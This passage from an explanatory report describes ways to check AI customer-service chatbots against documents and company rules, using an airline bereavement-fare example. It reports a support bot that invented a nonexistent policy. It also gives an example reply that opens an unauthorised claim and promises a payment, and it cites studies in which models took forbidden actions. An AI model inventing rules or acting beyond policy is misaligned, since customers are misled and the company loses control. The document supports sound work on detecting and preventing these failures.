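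### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required this since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. An airline that commissions its own branded chatbot is a provider. It must make sure people learn at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission interprets that exception narrowly.

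The duty covers AI systems that hold a real two-way exchange with people, without a human in between. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*, a law firm's account of the Commission's guidelines, drafts for support staff fall outside the duty only if an employee reviewed the particular reply and sent it. An employee's ability to step in is not enough. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not sufficient notice, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

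Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, with some exceptions. For systems on the market before August, this requirement took effect on 2 December 2026. The guidelines are not law. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission approved their content but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

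The airline should add this notice to its standard as a separate item. A checker that reads only the five sentences cannot tell whether the chat opened with a notice, so it also needs the start of the conversation. The notice does not excuse a false reply. Gleiss Lutz point out that advertising with a correct AI label can still break the law on misleading consumers.

### Testing whether the standard is clear

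A standard can seem clear to its writer but be unclear to others. The simplest test is to have two people grade the same replies independently and compare their grades.

Suppose two graders each mark 20 of 200 replies as bad, or 10%, with these results:

| | Second grader: bad | Second grader: good |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: bad | 10 | 10 |
| First grader: good | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 180 replies, or 90%. But most replies are fine, so two people who each marked 10% of them as bad at random would still agree on about 82%. Both would mark a given reply as bad with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would mark it as good with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which add up to 0.82.

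Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders get beyond chance, as a share of the most they could achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. A kappa of 0.44 is moderate on some published scales and weak on others. For this purpose it is weak, because of the 30 replies that at least one grader marked as bad, both marked only 10 as bad.

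The disagreements are more useful than the kappa value, because each one comes from either a grader's mistake or a gap in the standard. Suppose 12 of the 20 disagreements concern payment dates, and each grader marked a different six as bad. The airline adds its rule that a date must come from the payment record. Under that rule, six of the 12 replies are bad and six are fine. If the graders follow it and nothing else changes, they agree on 192 replies, and each still marks 20 as bad. Kappa rises to (0.96 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.78. The airline should confirm the improvement with new replies, because the graders have already discussed the old ones.

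With only 200 replies and so few bad ones, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Kappa also depends on how common bad replies are. If each grader marked half of the replies as bad and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. A company can sensibly add extra bad replies to its sample to get more disagreements to study, but it shouldn't compare the resulting kappa with one from ordinary traffic.

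Graders can agree and still be wrong. If two graders consult the same outdated fare page, they will agree on the wrong discount. Agreement does matter for later automation, because a company that tests a model as a judge against human labels can't learn much from labels that people dispute.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more graders if every reply gets the same number of grades. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing grades and can handle ordered scales, such as the harm grades from 0 to 3. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can give large disagreements more weight. In one common version the weight is the square of the gap, so a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. This suits the airline, because two graders who give a false deadline a 2 and a 3 have both noticed it.

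## Checking factual claims against documents and records

Once the airline has a written standard that two people apply the same way, a program can take over part of the grading. To check factual claims, the program splits the reply into separate statements and sets aside those that contain nothing to verify. It then searches for evidence on each remaining claim and checks whether the evidence supports it. Depending on the result, the system sends the reply, corrects it, withholds it or escalates the conversation.

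### Splitting the reply and finding evidence

A sentence can contain several claims. Sentence 3 of the airline's reply, "You can claim it up to 90 days after you fly", contains two: that a passenger can claim after flying, and that the limit is 90 days. At an airline with a 30-day limit, the first would be true and the second false. The program also has to replace "it" with "the bereavement fare", because "it" is unclear when the claim is read on its own.

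In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) at Cresta, a contact-centre software company, split claims more finely. They check one-sentence statements about customers' conversations. Their instructions break "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. The last claim is easy to overlook because no single word expresses it. If the delivery was slow but the customer was annoyed about the price, only that claim would be false. Zimmerman and colleagues classified whole sentences instead, because they considered splitting them with a language model less practical in a live system.

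Detectors that skip the second step, setting aside sentences with nothing to verify, raise many false alarms. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested two ready-made detectors on an Indian chatbot that helps people with consumer complaints. Only 28% of one detector's flags and 31% of the other's were correct, largely because both detectors flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks.

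Some sentences contain something to check even though they seem not to. Zimmerman and colleagues class "we can look into that for you" as having nothing to verify, although a customer may take it as a promise. A question can also rest on a false assumption, as "Which of your two claims do you mean?" does if the customer has made only one.

For the third step, a program can reuse the passages the model had when it wrote the reply, or it can search again. Anaokar and colleagues' detector fetches twice as many passages as the chatbot did, so that a true claim doesn't fail just because the right passage ranked slightly too low. The program also needs the customer's record, and sometimes the conversation. Anaokar and colleagues' detector once flagged an email address in a draft letter because no document contained it, although the user had supplied it earlier in the chat.

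The conversation is poor evidence about anything except the customer. If she writes "your colleague told me I have 90 days", that doesn't make 90 days the rule. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that uses the conversation to understand the request but never as proof of a claim. A sensible compromise is to rely on the customer for facts about herself, such as her email address, and on the documents for facts such as fares.

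The airline's reply then gives these results:

| Sentence | Claims to check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I am sorry for your loss. | None | None needed | Set aside |
| 2. Our bereavement fare is 20% below the standard fare. | The discount is 20% | Fare page | Supported |
| 3. You can claim it up to 90 days after you fly. | Passengers can claim after flying; the limit is 90 days | Fare page, which requires a request before travel | Contradicted |
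| 4. I have opened a claim for you. | The system opened a claim | System log | Supported if the log contains the claim |
| 5. You will have the money by Friday. | The airline will pay her; the money will arrive by Friday | Payment record, which contains no payment | Not found |

Many checkers combine "contradicted" and "not found" into one label, "unsupported". Separate labels are more useful because the program can correct a contradicted claim from the passage that contradicts it, while a claim with no evidence needs another search or an employee. Showing that the airline owes this customer nothing is harder than either, because the program has to apply the rule to the date of her flight.

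### Exact matching of prices, dates and order numbers

The simplest checker picks out prices, dates, order numbers, phone numbers and web addresses from the reply and looks for the same values in the documents and the record. It is fast, takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. It is a good way to catch errors a model makes in reading a record. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of replies written by models that call tools, has a category for such errors, such as a reply that gives the year as 2023 when the tool returned 2022.

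Matching fails when the same value is written in two ways. In *System X*, Bukhari, Khalid and Aamir (2026) ran this kind of check on replies from a small customer-support model. The check flagged a reply that gave a price as $3.50 because the record stored it as 3.5. A program therefore has to convert amounts and dates to one format before comparing them.

A match also shows only that a value appears somewhere in the evidence. If the airline's baggage page allows 90 days for lost-luggage claims and the search fetches that page, the "90 days" in sentence 3 would match and the false deadline would pass. Comparing the value with one particular field, such as the refund amount for this booking, is safer, but the program then has to work out which field the sentence is about.

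The more serious limit is that many false claims contain no value to match. For example, "You can still get the discount after your trip" would pass any check of this type. Bukhari and colleagues point out that invented policies and promises can pass their check. In two versions of their system, the check flagged only five replies, each for a web address of the kind someone would guess from the company's name.

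### Small models that test whether one text follows from another

A person can see that "Passengers must request the fare before they travel" conflicts with a reply's sentence allowing requests 90 days after the flight, even though the two sentences share few words. Researchers train small language models to make this judgement, which they call natural-language inference. The model takes two texts and classifies whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). To check a reply, the program supplies the company's passage as the first text and a claim from the reply as the second. A neutral result means the passage doesn't support the claim.

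Zimmerman and colleagues ran an early test of such models on real customer-service data. They took about 50 past conversations from each of four companies. The companies were using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and the team had four other models write further replies for variety. Three annotators labelled the sentences, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.79. The checker runs two small classifiers in sequence. The first identifies sentences that contain something to verify, and the second checks whether the fetched articles support them. The team tried a single classifier with all three labels, but it tended to confuse unsupported claims with small talk.

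They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of precision and recall. A checker with 80% recall and 50% precision has an F1 of 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.62.

For unsupported claims, the two classifiers averaged 0.85 across the four companies, while GPT-3.5 with a written prompt averaged 0.60. Much of the difference came from greetings and small talk. When the checkers judged only sentences with something to verify, the classifiers scored 0.93 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.83.

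The 0.60 is a poor guide to how prompted models perform today, because GPT-3.5 is long out of date. The test was also small. The team kept a fifth of its sentences for testing, which left only about 95 unsupported ones across all four companies. About 30% of all the sentences were unsupported, and a system with that many errors shouldn't be talking to customers. When errors are rarer, precision falls, and so does F1. In the first section's example, tidier documents cut the number of bad replies from 50 in 1,000 to 5, and the same checker's F1 would drop from 0.62 to about 0.16. F1 scores from tests with different shares of errors are therefore not directly comparable, and a company shouldn't expect a published score to hold on its own traffic.

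The main argument for small models is speed. *RAGulator* (Poey, Liu and Zhong, 2025) describes one built for internal use at the bank OCBC. It checked about 19 sentences a second on a single graphics processor, while a prompted model with 70 billion parameters checked about 3 a second on four newer ones. Their F1 scores were almost equal on questions about sustainability documents, at 0.78 for the small model and 0.79 for the large one. On credit-policy documents, the small model scored 0.80 and the large one 0.68.

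At OCBC, the checker examines each sentence as soon as the model has written it, and the user sees only the sentences that pass. This suits an employee who is waiting for a long answer. It is riskier with a customer, who may read about a discount before the system blocks the sentence about the deadline. Replies to customers are usually short enough to hold back until every sentence has been checked.

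Some of these models can process only about 500 tokens at once. Poey and colleagues cut long documents into pieces and accept a sentence if any piece supports it. This method could reject a true claim that depends on two distant passages, because no single piece would support it.

### Asking a large model to check the claims

A company can also give a large general model the claims, the evidence and written instructions for judging the claims. This requires no training data, and the model can explain each flag and consider what a passage implies. This method is slower and costs more per reply, and the company needs to test the model's verdicts against human ones.

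Shin and colleagues tested 17 models on 410 statements about invented contact-centre conversations, of which 65 were wrong. OpenAI's o1 was best at finding the wrong statements, with an F1 of 0.86, and several other large models scored above 0.80. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, scored between 0.29 and 0.50 depending on the prompt. Asking it to write out its reasoning first lowered its score, from 0.50 to 0.31 when the prompt gave detailed instructions.

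All of these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. However, the test left out statements that people could reasonably disagree about, such as whether a customer who said she was "concerned" was frustrated. It also used summaries of conversations rather than replies to customers, so the evidence was often only implied. That may be why two models built to detect hallucinations scored only 0.60 and 0.43. Specialised small models seem to do well when a document states the answer explicitly and less well when a reader has to infer it.

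Anaokar and colleagues' test is closer to customer service. Legal experts held 115 conversations with the complaints chatbot, averaging about seven turns. The detector summarises the conversation so far and lists every suspicious statement. It grades each for seriousness from 1 to 5 and drops any below 4. In a reply about consumer courts, it gave unsupported phone numbers a 5 and a closing offer of further help a 1. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the detector had a recall of 0.94, a precision of 0.54 and an F1 score of 0.69. The two ready-made detectors had slightly higher recall, but their F1 scores were only 0.43 and 0.46.

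So almost half of this detector's flags were wrong, even after it had dropped the harmless ones. Its recall may also be overstated, because the reviewers could see its output while looking for errors it had missed. One error it missed was an invented street address for an Air India office, which read naturally. The detector is also slow. Anaokar and colleagues estimate that it takes about 23 minutes per conversation on modest hardware, compared with 9 for the chatbot itself, and suggest using it for audits after the event.

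Stoianov and colleagues, at the technology company T-Tech, checked a live support system for a referral programme, which pays customers for bringing in friends. Their checker, based on GPT-5.5, looks for unsupported claims, distortions of the evidence and breaches of the response rules. They compared it with human reviewers on 1,025 answers, counting an answer as bad if at least one reviewer had flagged it. The checker had a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.78. The team reviewed all 291 disagreements and found 103 real errors that the checker had missed. Most of the other disagreements came from faulty human labels or from additions that the reviewers considered harmless. Results also depend heavily on the choice of model, since four models with identical instructions flagged between 1.5% and 9.5% of the same system's answers.

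### Asking the same question several times

Repeated sampling needs no documents. The program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measures how closely the answers agree in meaning. The usual measure is semantic entropy, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Farquhar and others (2024).

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes the calculation. An entailment model compares the answers with one another and puts two in the same group if each follows from the other. "Up to 90 days after you fly" and "within 90 days of your flight" go together. "After you fly" belongs in a different group, because it follows from the 90-day answer but the 90-day answer doesn't follow from it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

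semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose the airline's program collects ten answers to the question "When can a passenger claim the bereavement fare?" Five answers are "before travel", three are "up to 90 days after" and two are "up to 30 days after". The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they fell into ten different groups. The company chooses a threshold and treats the answers to a question as doubtful when their entropy is above it.

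For longer replies, the same paper scores one claim at a time. The method generates 25 new versions of the reply, finds the shares that support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy of those three shares. A company that copies this method should look at the shares as well as the entropy, because the entropy would be 0 whether all 25 versions supported the claim or all 25 contradicted it.

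The main weakness is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. In a test of Llama 3 8B, an older open model, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that all ten answers were identical for about 12% of hallucinations. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports much higher figures because it also counts answers as agreeing when they have the same meaning but different wording. The repeated answers all agreed, giving an entropy of 0, for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination, depending on the dataset. The 99% was for financial summaries, which is discouraging for customer service because there, too, the model works from a text it has been given.

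A model's uncertainty about individual words can help identify some wrong unanimous answers. On six of the seven datasets, this uncertainty was typically higher for wrong unanimous answers than for right ones. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong unanimous answers had less uncertainty than the typical right one.

If the search fetches the airline's old help article with the 90-day rule, all ten answers will probably repeat that rule, and the entropy will be 0. Repeated sampling is more useful when the system has no good source and the model is guessing, but it requires generating ten answers to send one.

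### Questions that the documents don't answer

Ideally, a system detects that the documents don't contain the answer before it writes a reply. Roig's trap questions showed that models don't do this reliably on their own. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looks for a signal in the model's internal activations that a question is unanswerable. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't see those activations.

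An easier method is to instruct the model to write "No answer" when the evidence is insufficient. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on one technical dataset, and three models had F1 scores above 0.88. These scores are less impressive than they sound. In one setting, Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.896 and was right on 83.2% of questions, which implies that at least 72% of the questions belonged to the category for which F1 was calculated. A program that put every question in that category would have had an F1 of at least 0.84.

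A support bot at Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, answered a customer's question for which there was no source. In April 2025, users were logged out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to support and received an email from the bot, signed "Sam". According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that it called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

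Anysphere had no such policy, and Sam was a bot. The story spread among programmers, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, denied on Reddit that the policy existed, apologised, and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

Exact matching would probably have passed this email, because the invented rule contained no price, date or order number. A checker that looked only for contradictions might have passed it too, since a company has no reason to publish a denial of a rule it never made. The only sign of the error was that no document supported the claim. To catch such an error, a checker has to flag every claim about a company rule that it finds no evidence for.

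Neither report explains whether the bot had any documents to work from or whether anything checked its replies. The user had asked about a fault whose cause the company was still investigating, so there may have been no correct answer available. Ideally, the bot would have said that the cause was not yet known and passed the user's message to an engineer.

### How errors get past the checks

When the search fetches the wrong passage, the checker usually flags nearly everything in the reply, and the program can respond by searching again with the claim itself as the query. Zimmerman and colleagues found that their checker made more mistakes when the fetched articles matched the customer's question poorly, with a correlation of −0.95. A wrong passage that closely resembles the right one, such as a partner airline's page on bereavement fares, is more dangerous because it supports the claim,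 so the checker raises no flag.

Better search doesn't always reduce hallucination. In 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base, Stoianov and colleagues replaced their final model's search results with the correct passages. The share of answers flagged for hallucination barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.2%. Their knowledge base was small (about 47,000 tokens in 12 files) and they had just revised it, so a company with thousands of overlapping articles would probably gain more from better search.

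An error caused by an out-of-date document shows up only after the check, through complaints or when employees tell customers something different from what is in the documents. For example, if many employees give a 15% discount but the fare page still lists 20%, somebody should check whether the page is out of date.

A checker can accept a false claim when the rest of the sentence is correct. Zimmerman and colleagues' checker accepted a sentence about the motorcyclist Freddie Frith that described his racing career correctly but gave the wrong birth and death dates. If an airline reply joined the true discount and the false deadline in one sentence, a checker might likewise accept both. Splitting the sentence into claims and checking each one largely solves this problem.

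Splitting doesn't help when every part of a sentence is true but the whole suggests something false. Another sentence in the same test stated that the politician James Blair served in the South Carolina legislature "after the Revolutionary War". He did, but the wording suggests that he had lived through the war, and he was born after it ended. Sentence 4 of the airline's reply has the same fault. The system may have opened a claim, but the customer will assume from this that she qualifies for the discount. To catch such errors, a checker has to infer what the customer would conclude from the reply and test that conclusion too. A large model can attempt this inference, which is beyond exact matching.

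Accuracy also drops as the evidence gets longer. For every model that Zimmerman and colleagues examined for this effect, input length and the share of wrong verdicts were positively correlated, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Fetching extra passages to avoid false alarms can therefore introduce other errors. One solution is to search widely but show the checker only the few passages closest to each claim.

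### What to do with a flagged reply

A flagged claim may still be true. Stoianov and colleagues had a GPT-5.2 system check 8,680 factual claims from 2,760 replies that human support staff had sent. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims or questions. The system was set to flag too many claims rather than too few, so the true share of unsupported claims is probably nearer a fifth than a quarter. Few of these claims seem to have been mistakes, since a manual review found staff errors in at most about 5% of the examples inspected. About half of the unresolved claims concerned details missing from the customer records that the system could see.

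The airline can reduce such false alarms by using the flags to find and fill gaps in its documents. At T-Tech, for example, the checker found no source for a statement that a status update takes up to 96 hours. An editor added the rule to the knowledge base so that later replies could use it.

When a claim is wrong, the system can delete it, replace it with text from the source or have a model rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared these methods on 916 flagged answers. All three reduced hallucinations, deletion most of all, while rewriting kept most of the content. The models used to judge the results ranked the methods in the same order but gave different estimates of how much each one helped. The paper also warns that a system can always improve its hallucination score by deleting more of the answer.

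Having a model reread its own draft helps less when the model is already good. At T-Tech, GPT-5.5 drafted an answer, checked it for unsupported claims and rule violations, and revised it. This cut the share of flagged answers from 17.5% to 15.8%, but slightly fewer responses met the customer's need. Anaokar and colleagues saw larger gains with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. A general editing pass reduced hallucinations from 0.77 to 0.45 per turn, while checking claim by claim reduced them to 0.59. However, slightly fewer conversations contained any hallucination after claim-by-claim checking (50%) than after the general pass (57%). It is uncertain which method works better, because the team tested each version on only 30 simulated conversations and counted hallucinations with its own detector.

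Deleting sentences 3 and 5 from the airline's reply would be a mistake, because the customer would still read that a bereavement fare exists and that the airline has opened a claim for her, and she would reasonably expect some money. The reply needs to state the rule in place of the false deadline, for instance: "Passengers have to ask for this fare before they travel, so I'm afraid I can't apply it to last week's flight." An employee also has to deal with the claim that the system opened, because rewriting the reply won't close it.

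## Checking promises and actions against company rules

The airline would do better to stop a forbidden claim before the system opens it than to have an employee close it afterwards. To do this, it has to check promises and actions against the company rules. This is harder than finding a passage that supports a sentence, because most rules have conditions.

Suppose the airline's full bereavement rule requires passengers to ask before they travel and show proof of the death, and excludes sale tickets. A customer who hasn't flown yet asks for the fare, and the model replies, "Yes, you can have 20% off." A checker that only looks for support may pass the reply, because the fare page offers bereaved passengers 20% off. But the reply is true only if she has proof and isn't using a sale ticket, and the fare page doesn't contain that information about her.

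A checker for such rules has to find the customer details that each condition depends on and work out the result. A company can translate its rules into formal logic, write them as program code, or have a second model read the conversation before any action runs.

### Translating rules into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that uses formal logic. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how they built it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model reads the company's document in pieces and turns each statement into variables and rules. The service merges variables that mean the same thing. Employees can then read the rules in structured English, correct them, and test them on questions with known answers.

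For the bereavement fare, the variables might be relativeDied, proofSent, saleTicket, askedBeforeTravel and eligible, each of which is either true or false. The whole rule is then

eligible ⇔ relativeDied ∧ proofSent ∧ ¬saleTicket ∧ askedBeforeTravel

where ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The documentation page AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* recommends if-then rules, so the airline would store this as several rules, including these two:

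```
(=> (and relativeDied proofSent (not saleTicket) askedBeforeTravel) eligible)
(=> (not askedBeforeTravel) (not eligible))
```

The arrow comes first, then the condition, then the result, so the second line means that a passenger who didn't ask before travel isn't eligible.

When the service checks a reply, language models translate it into the same variables. Each translation has a premise, which describes the circumstances, and a claim. For sentence 3, "You can claim it up to 90 days after you fly", the premise is (not askedBeforeTravel) and the claim is eligible.

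The next step uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Given the rules and the premise, it tests whether the claim could be true and whether it could be false. For sentence 3, the second rule makes "eligible" false, so the claim can't be true. The service returns the verdict "invalid" and the rule that the claim breaks.

| Verdict | Could the claim be true? | Could it be false? | Example |
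|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | No | "You can't claim it after you fly" |
| Invalid | No | Yes | Sentence 3 |
| Satisfiable | Yes | Yes | "You can have 20% off", when nobody knows whether she has proof |
| Impossible | No | No | Any claim, if the customer's own details contradict each other |

AWS advises companies to send valid replies and to rewrite or block invalid ones. If a reply is satisfiable, the model can add the missing conditions or ask the customer about them.

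A missing rule can change the verdict. If the airline had stored only the first of the two lines above, its rules would establish when a passenger qualifies but would never rule anyone out, so sentence 3 would be satisfiable. AWS lets companies send satisfiable replies with a caveat, so the false deadline could reach the customer. An example rule in the documentation likewise makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible for parental leave but doesn't exclude anyone else.

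Logic is most useful when conditions interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, with 25% off in low season and 40% off for seniors, plus a $10 fee for processing the senior discount and 10% tax. Visitors can buy credit at $0.60 per dollar and use it for up to half the price, but doing so caps the senior discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in low season. The solver found that she can if she buys $15 of credit for $9, which brings the total to about $35.34. Without credit she would pay $35.75, which makes "No" look right, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both now old models, accepted that answer.

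### What "up to 99%" measures

In a launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the company advertises the 99% without defining it. A shorter notice, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". An and colleagues report a similar figure, 99.4%, for what they call soundness:

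soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

The service was tested on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. It checked each answer three times, making 1,689 decisions, and approved a wrong answer in 10 of them. Its score of 99.4% is the share of decisions that were not wrong approvals (1 − 10/1,689). The score doesn't count correct answers that were rejected, so a checker that approved nothing would get 100%.

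| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with written instructions | 400 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 |

The service approved only 15% of the correct answers. If a company flagged every answer the service didn't approve, recall would be 98% but precision only 36%. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. A third of the answers in this test were wrong, so that share would be lower for a system that made fewer mistakes. An and colleagues made the wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition, and they acknowledge that real errors may look different.

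They argue that withholding approval is not a failure, because a model can revise the answer or an employee can take over. With rules from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service judged valid from 9% to 46%. More than half of the answers would still need some other check. Each check takes 5–15 seconds on average, so with three rounds of revision a customer would wait between 20 seconds and a minute for the checks alone.

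### Errors in the translation

The solver is exact, but the language models that translate sentences into formulas can make mistakes. Requiring three translations to agree reduces these errors, as the table shows, but if all three models mistranslate a sentence in the same way, the solver will check the wrong formula.

The translation of the rules can also be wrong. In one case study, Ryanair's refund policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, then lists exceptions. The automatic translation turned the opening sentence into an absolute rule. When a test answer correctly offered a refund to a passenger whom the airline had refused to board, the service returned "impossible" because two of its rules conflicted.

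Some gaps were in the policy itself, which didn't settle what happens if a relative dies on the day of travel.

Reviewing and correcting the Ryanair rules took several hours. Before the review, the service approved 2 of 18 wrong answers and 11 of 44 correct ones. Afterwards, it approved none of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones. The service became clearly more useful, but 18 wrong answers are too few to show that wrong approvals are rare. If the true rate of wrong approvals were 15%, a test of this size would find none about one time in twenty.

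AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes an update that can change the rules automatically until they pass the company's tests. A company that uses it should keep some tests out of this process, because rules adjusted to fit one set of questions may fail on others.

The user guide, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, lists further limits. The service handles only US English and needs the complete reply. It doesn't block anything, so the company's own software has to act on the result. It also checks only what the variables cover. In one of AWS's examples, a student says a fake doctor's note lets them hand in homework late. The service might mark this valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine. For the airline, sentence 5 would go unchecked unless the rules had a variable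 for payment dates.

### Valid statements that mislead

A solver can also accept a true sentence that suggests something false, even if the translation is perfect. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) points out that people draw conclusions from a sentence that don't logically follow from it.

Suppose the airline's model replies to the bereaved customer, "If you don't have a death certificate, you can't get the fare now." The sentence is valid because she has already flown and can't get the fare with or without a certificate. But most readers would take it to mean that she can get the fare if she has one, and she might spend an afternoon looking for it. Chan and colleagues list similar problems with "or" and "possible". "You might not qualify" follows from the fact that she doesn't qualify, but it suggests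 that she might.

They propose having a language model list the conclusions that readers would probably draw, then checking each one with logic and scoring the original statement by the share that pass. In the example, the conclusion "with a certificate, you can get the fare" would fail. The paper argues for the method but doesn't test it. They expect that models will sometimes invent irrelevant conclusions. They also warn against rejecting a statement whenever one of the conclusions is unprovable, because people reasonably accept many such conclusions.

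Unlike a fact-checker of other people's statements, a company controls the wording of its customer-service replies, so it has an easier remedy. The airline can instruct its model to give the decision first and mention only the conditions that affect this customer. A reply such as "You can't get the fare, because you have already flown" leaves much less room for a false conclusion.

### Writing rules as program code

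Before the system can open a claim, the model has to request the action from a tool and supply details such as the booking number and the type of claim. Ordinary code can inspect that request. For the bereavement rule, it could be this short:

```
if claim.type == "bereavement" and today >= booking.flight_date:
    block("Passengers must ask for this fare before they travel.")
```

This code would have stopped the claim in sentence 4. Like exact matching, it is fast and consistent, and it doesn't depend on how the customer phrased her request. But it needs the right flight date, so it should take the date from the booking record, not from the model.

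In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules of this kind for simulated airline, retail and telecoms companies. They used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the program applies the rules exactly as written. The program reads the company's database and a log of earlier events, and it blocks an action if any information it needs is missing. Five small and medium-sized Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions in 1,390 conversations without the rules, and none when the rules were in place.

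Blocking actions that broke the rules modestly reduced the share of tasks the models completed, from 72.7% without the rules to 68.9% when the program told them only that an action hadn't run. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, and that smaller drop could be due to chance. The proof doesn't cover rules that the programmers left out or misread. Such mistakes are possible because a language model drafted the code from the written policies and people corrected it by hand.

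Language models can also write the whole checker. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a model generated checking code from a written policy. With feedback from this code, Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, completed 87% of telecoms tasks, up from 32%. Another model still has to extract some of the values the code checks, so an extraction error can lead to a wrong verdict.

Some conditions are hard to put into code. A rule might require the customer to agree to a charge, but customers can agree in vague terms such as "go on then" or "I suppose so". In *SCOPE* (2026), small models answer narrow questions such as "Did the customer agree?" and code combines the answers. Sankar and colleagues avoid interpreting the chat by having the customer confirm the exact action on a separate screen, though in their experiments another model stood in for that screen and made some mistakes. A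 confirmation button seems well worth the extra click when an action is expensive or irreversible.

### Reading the conversation before an action runs

PolicyGuard, described in *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), uses a language model as the checker. When the assistant requests an action that would change something, rather than just a lookup, the checker receives the request, the written rules, a checklist for that type of action and the whole conversation. It marks each item on the checklist as met or not met, then passes or blocks the action. If it blocks the action, it sends the assistant a sentence or two on what is missing, such as "ask whether she wants insurance".

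To find out how many rules need this treatment, Kang and colleagues split a simulated airline's policy into 43 requirements. They found that 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup, so a program that sees only the details of the requested action can't check them. According to their list, ten of the 29 need only a record, such as the customer's membership level, so code with access to the database could check these. The other 19 depend at least partly on what somebody said.

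They also prove that more computing power can't make up for not seeing the conversation. Let p be the probability that an action follows the rules, given everything that came before it. A checker that sees only the action has a mean squared error at least as large as that of the best fully informed checker plus the average variance of p among identical requests. Suppose the customer agreed beforehand to half of all identical booking requests (p = 1) and not to the other half (p = 0). The variance of p is then 0.25. A checker that sees only the request can do no better than give each one a probability of 0.5, while one that reads the conversation could be right every time.

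### Getting a task right every time

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on τ²-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. In 24 of its 50 airline tasks, the assistant should refuse a request that breaks the rules, and in the other 26 it should carry out an action. Each assistant tried every task four times, and a task counted as a success only if all four attempts were right.

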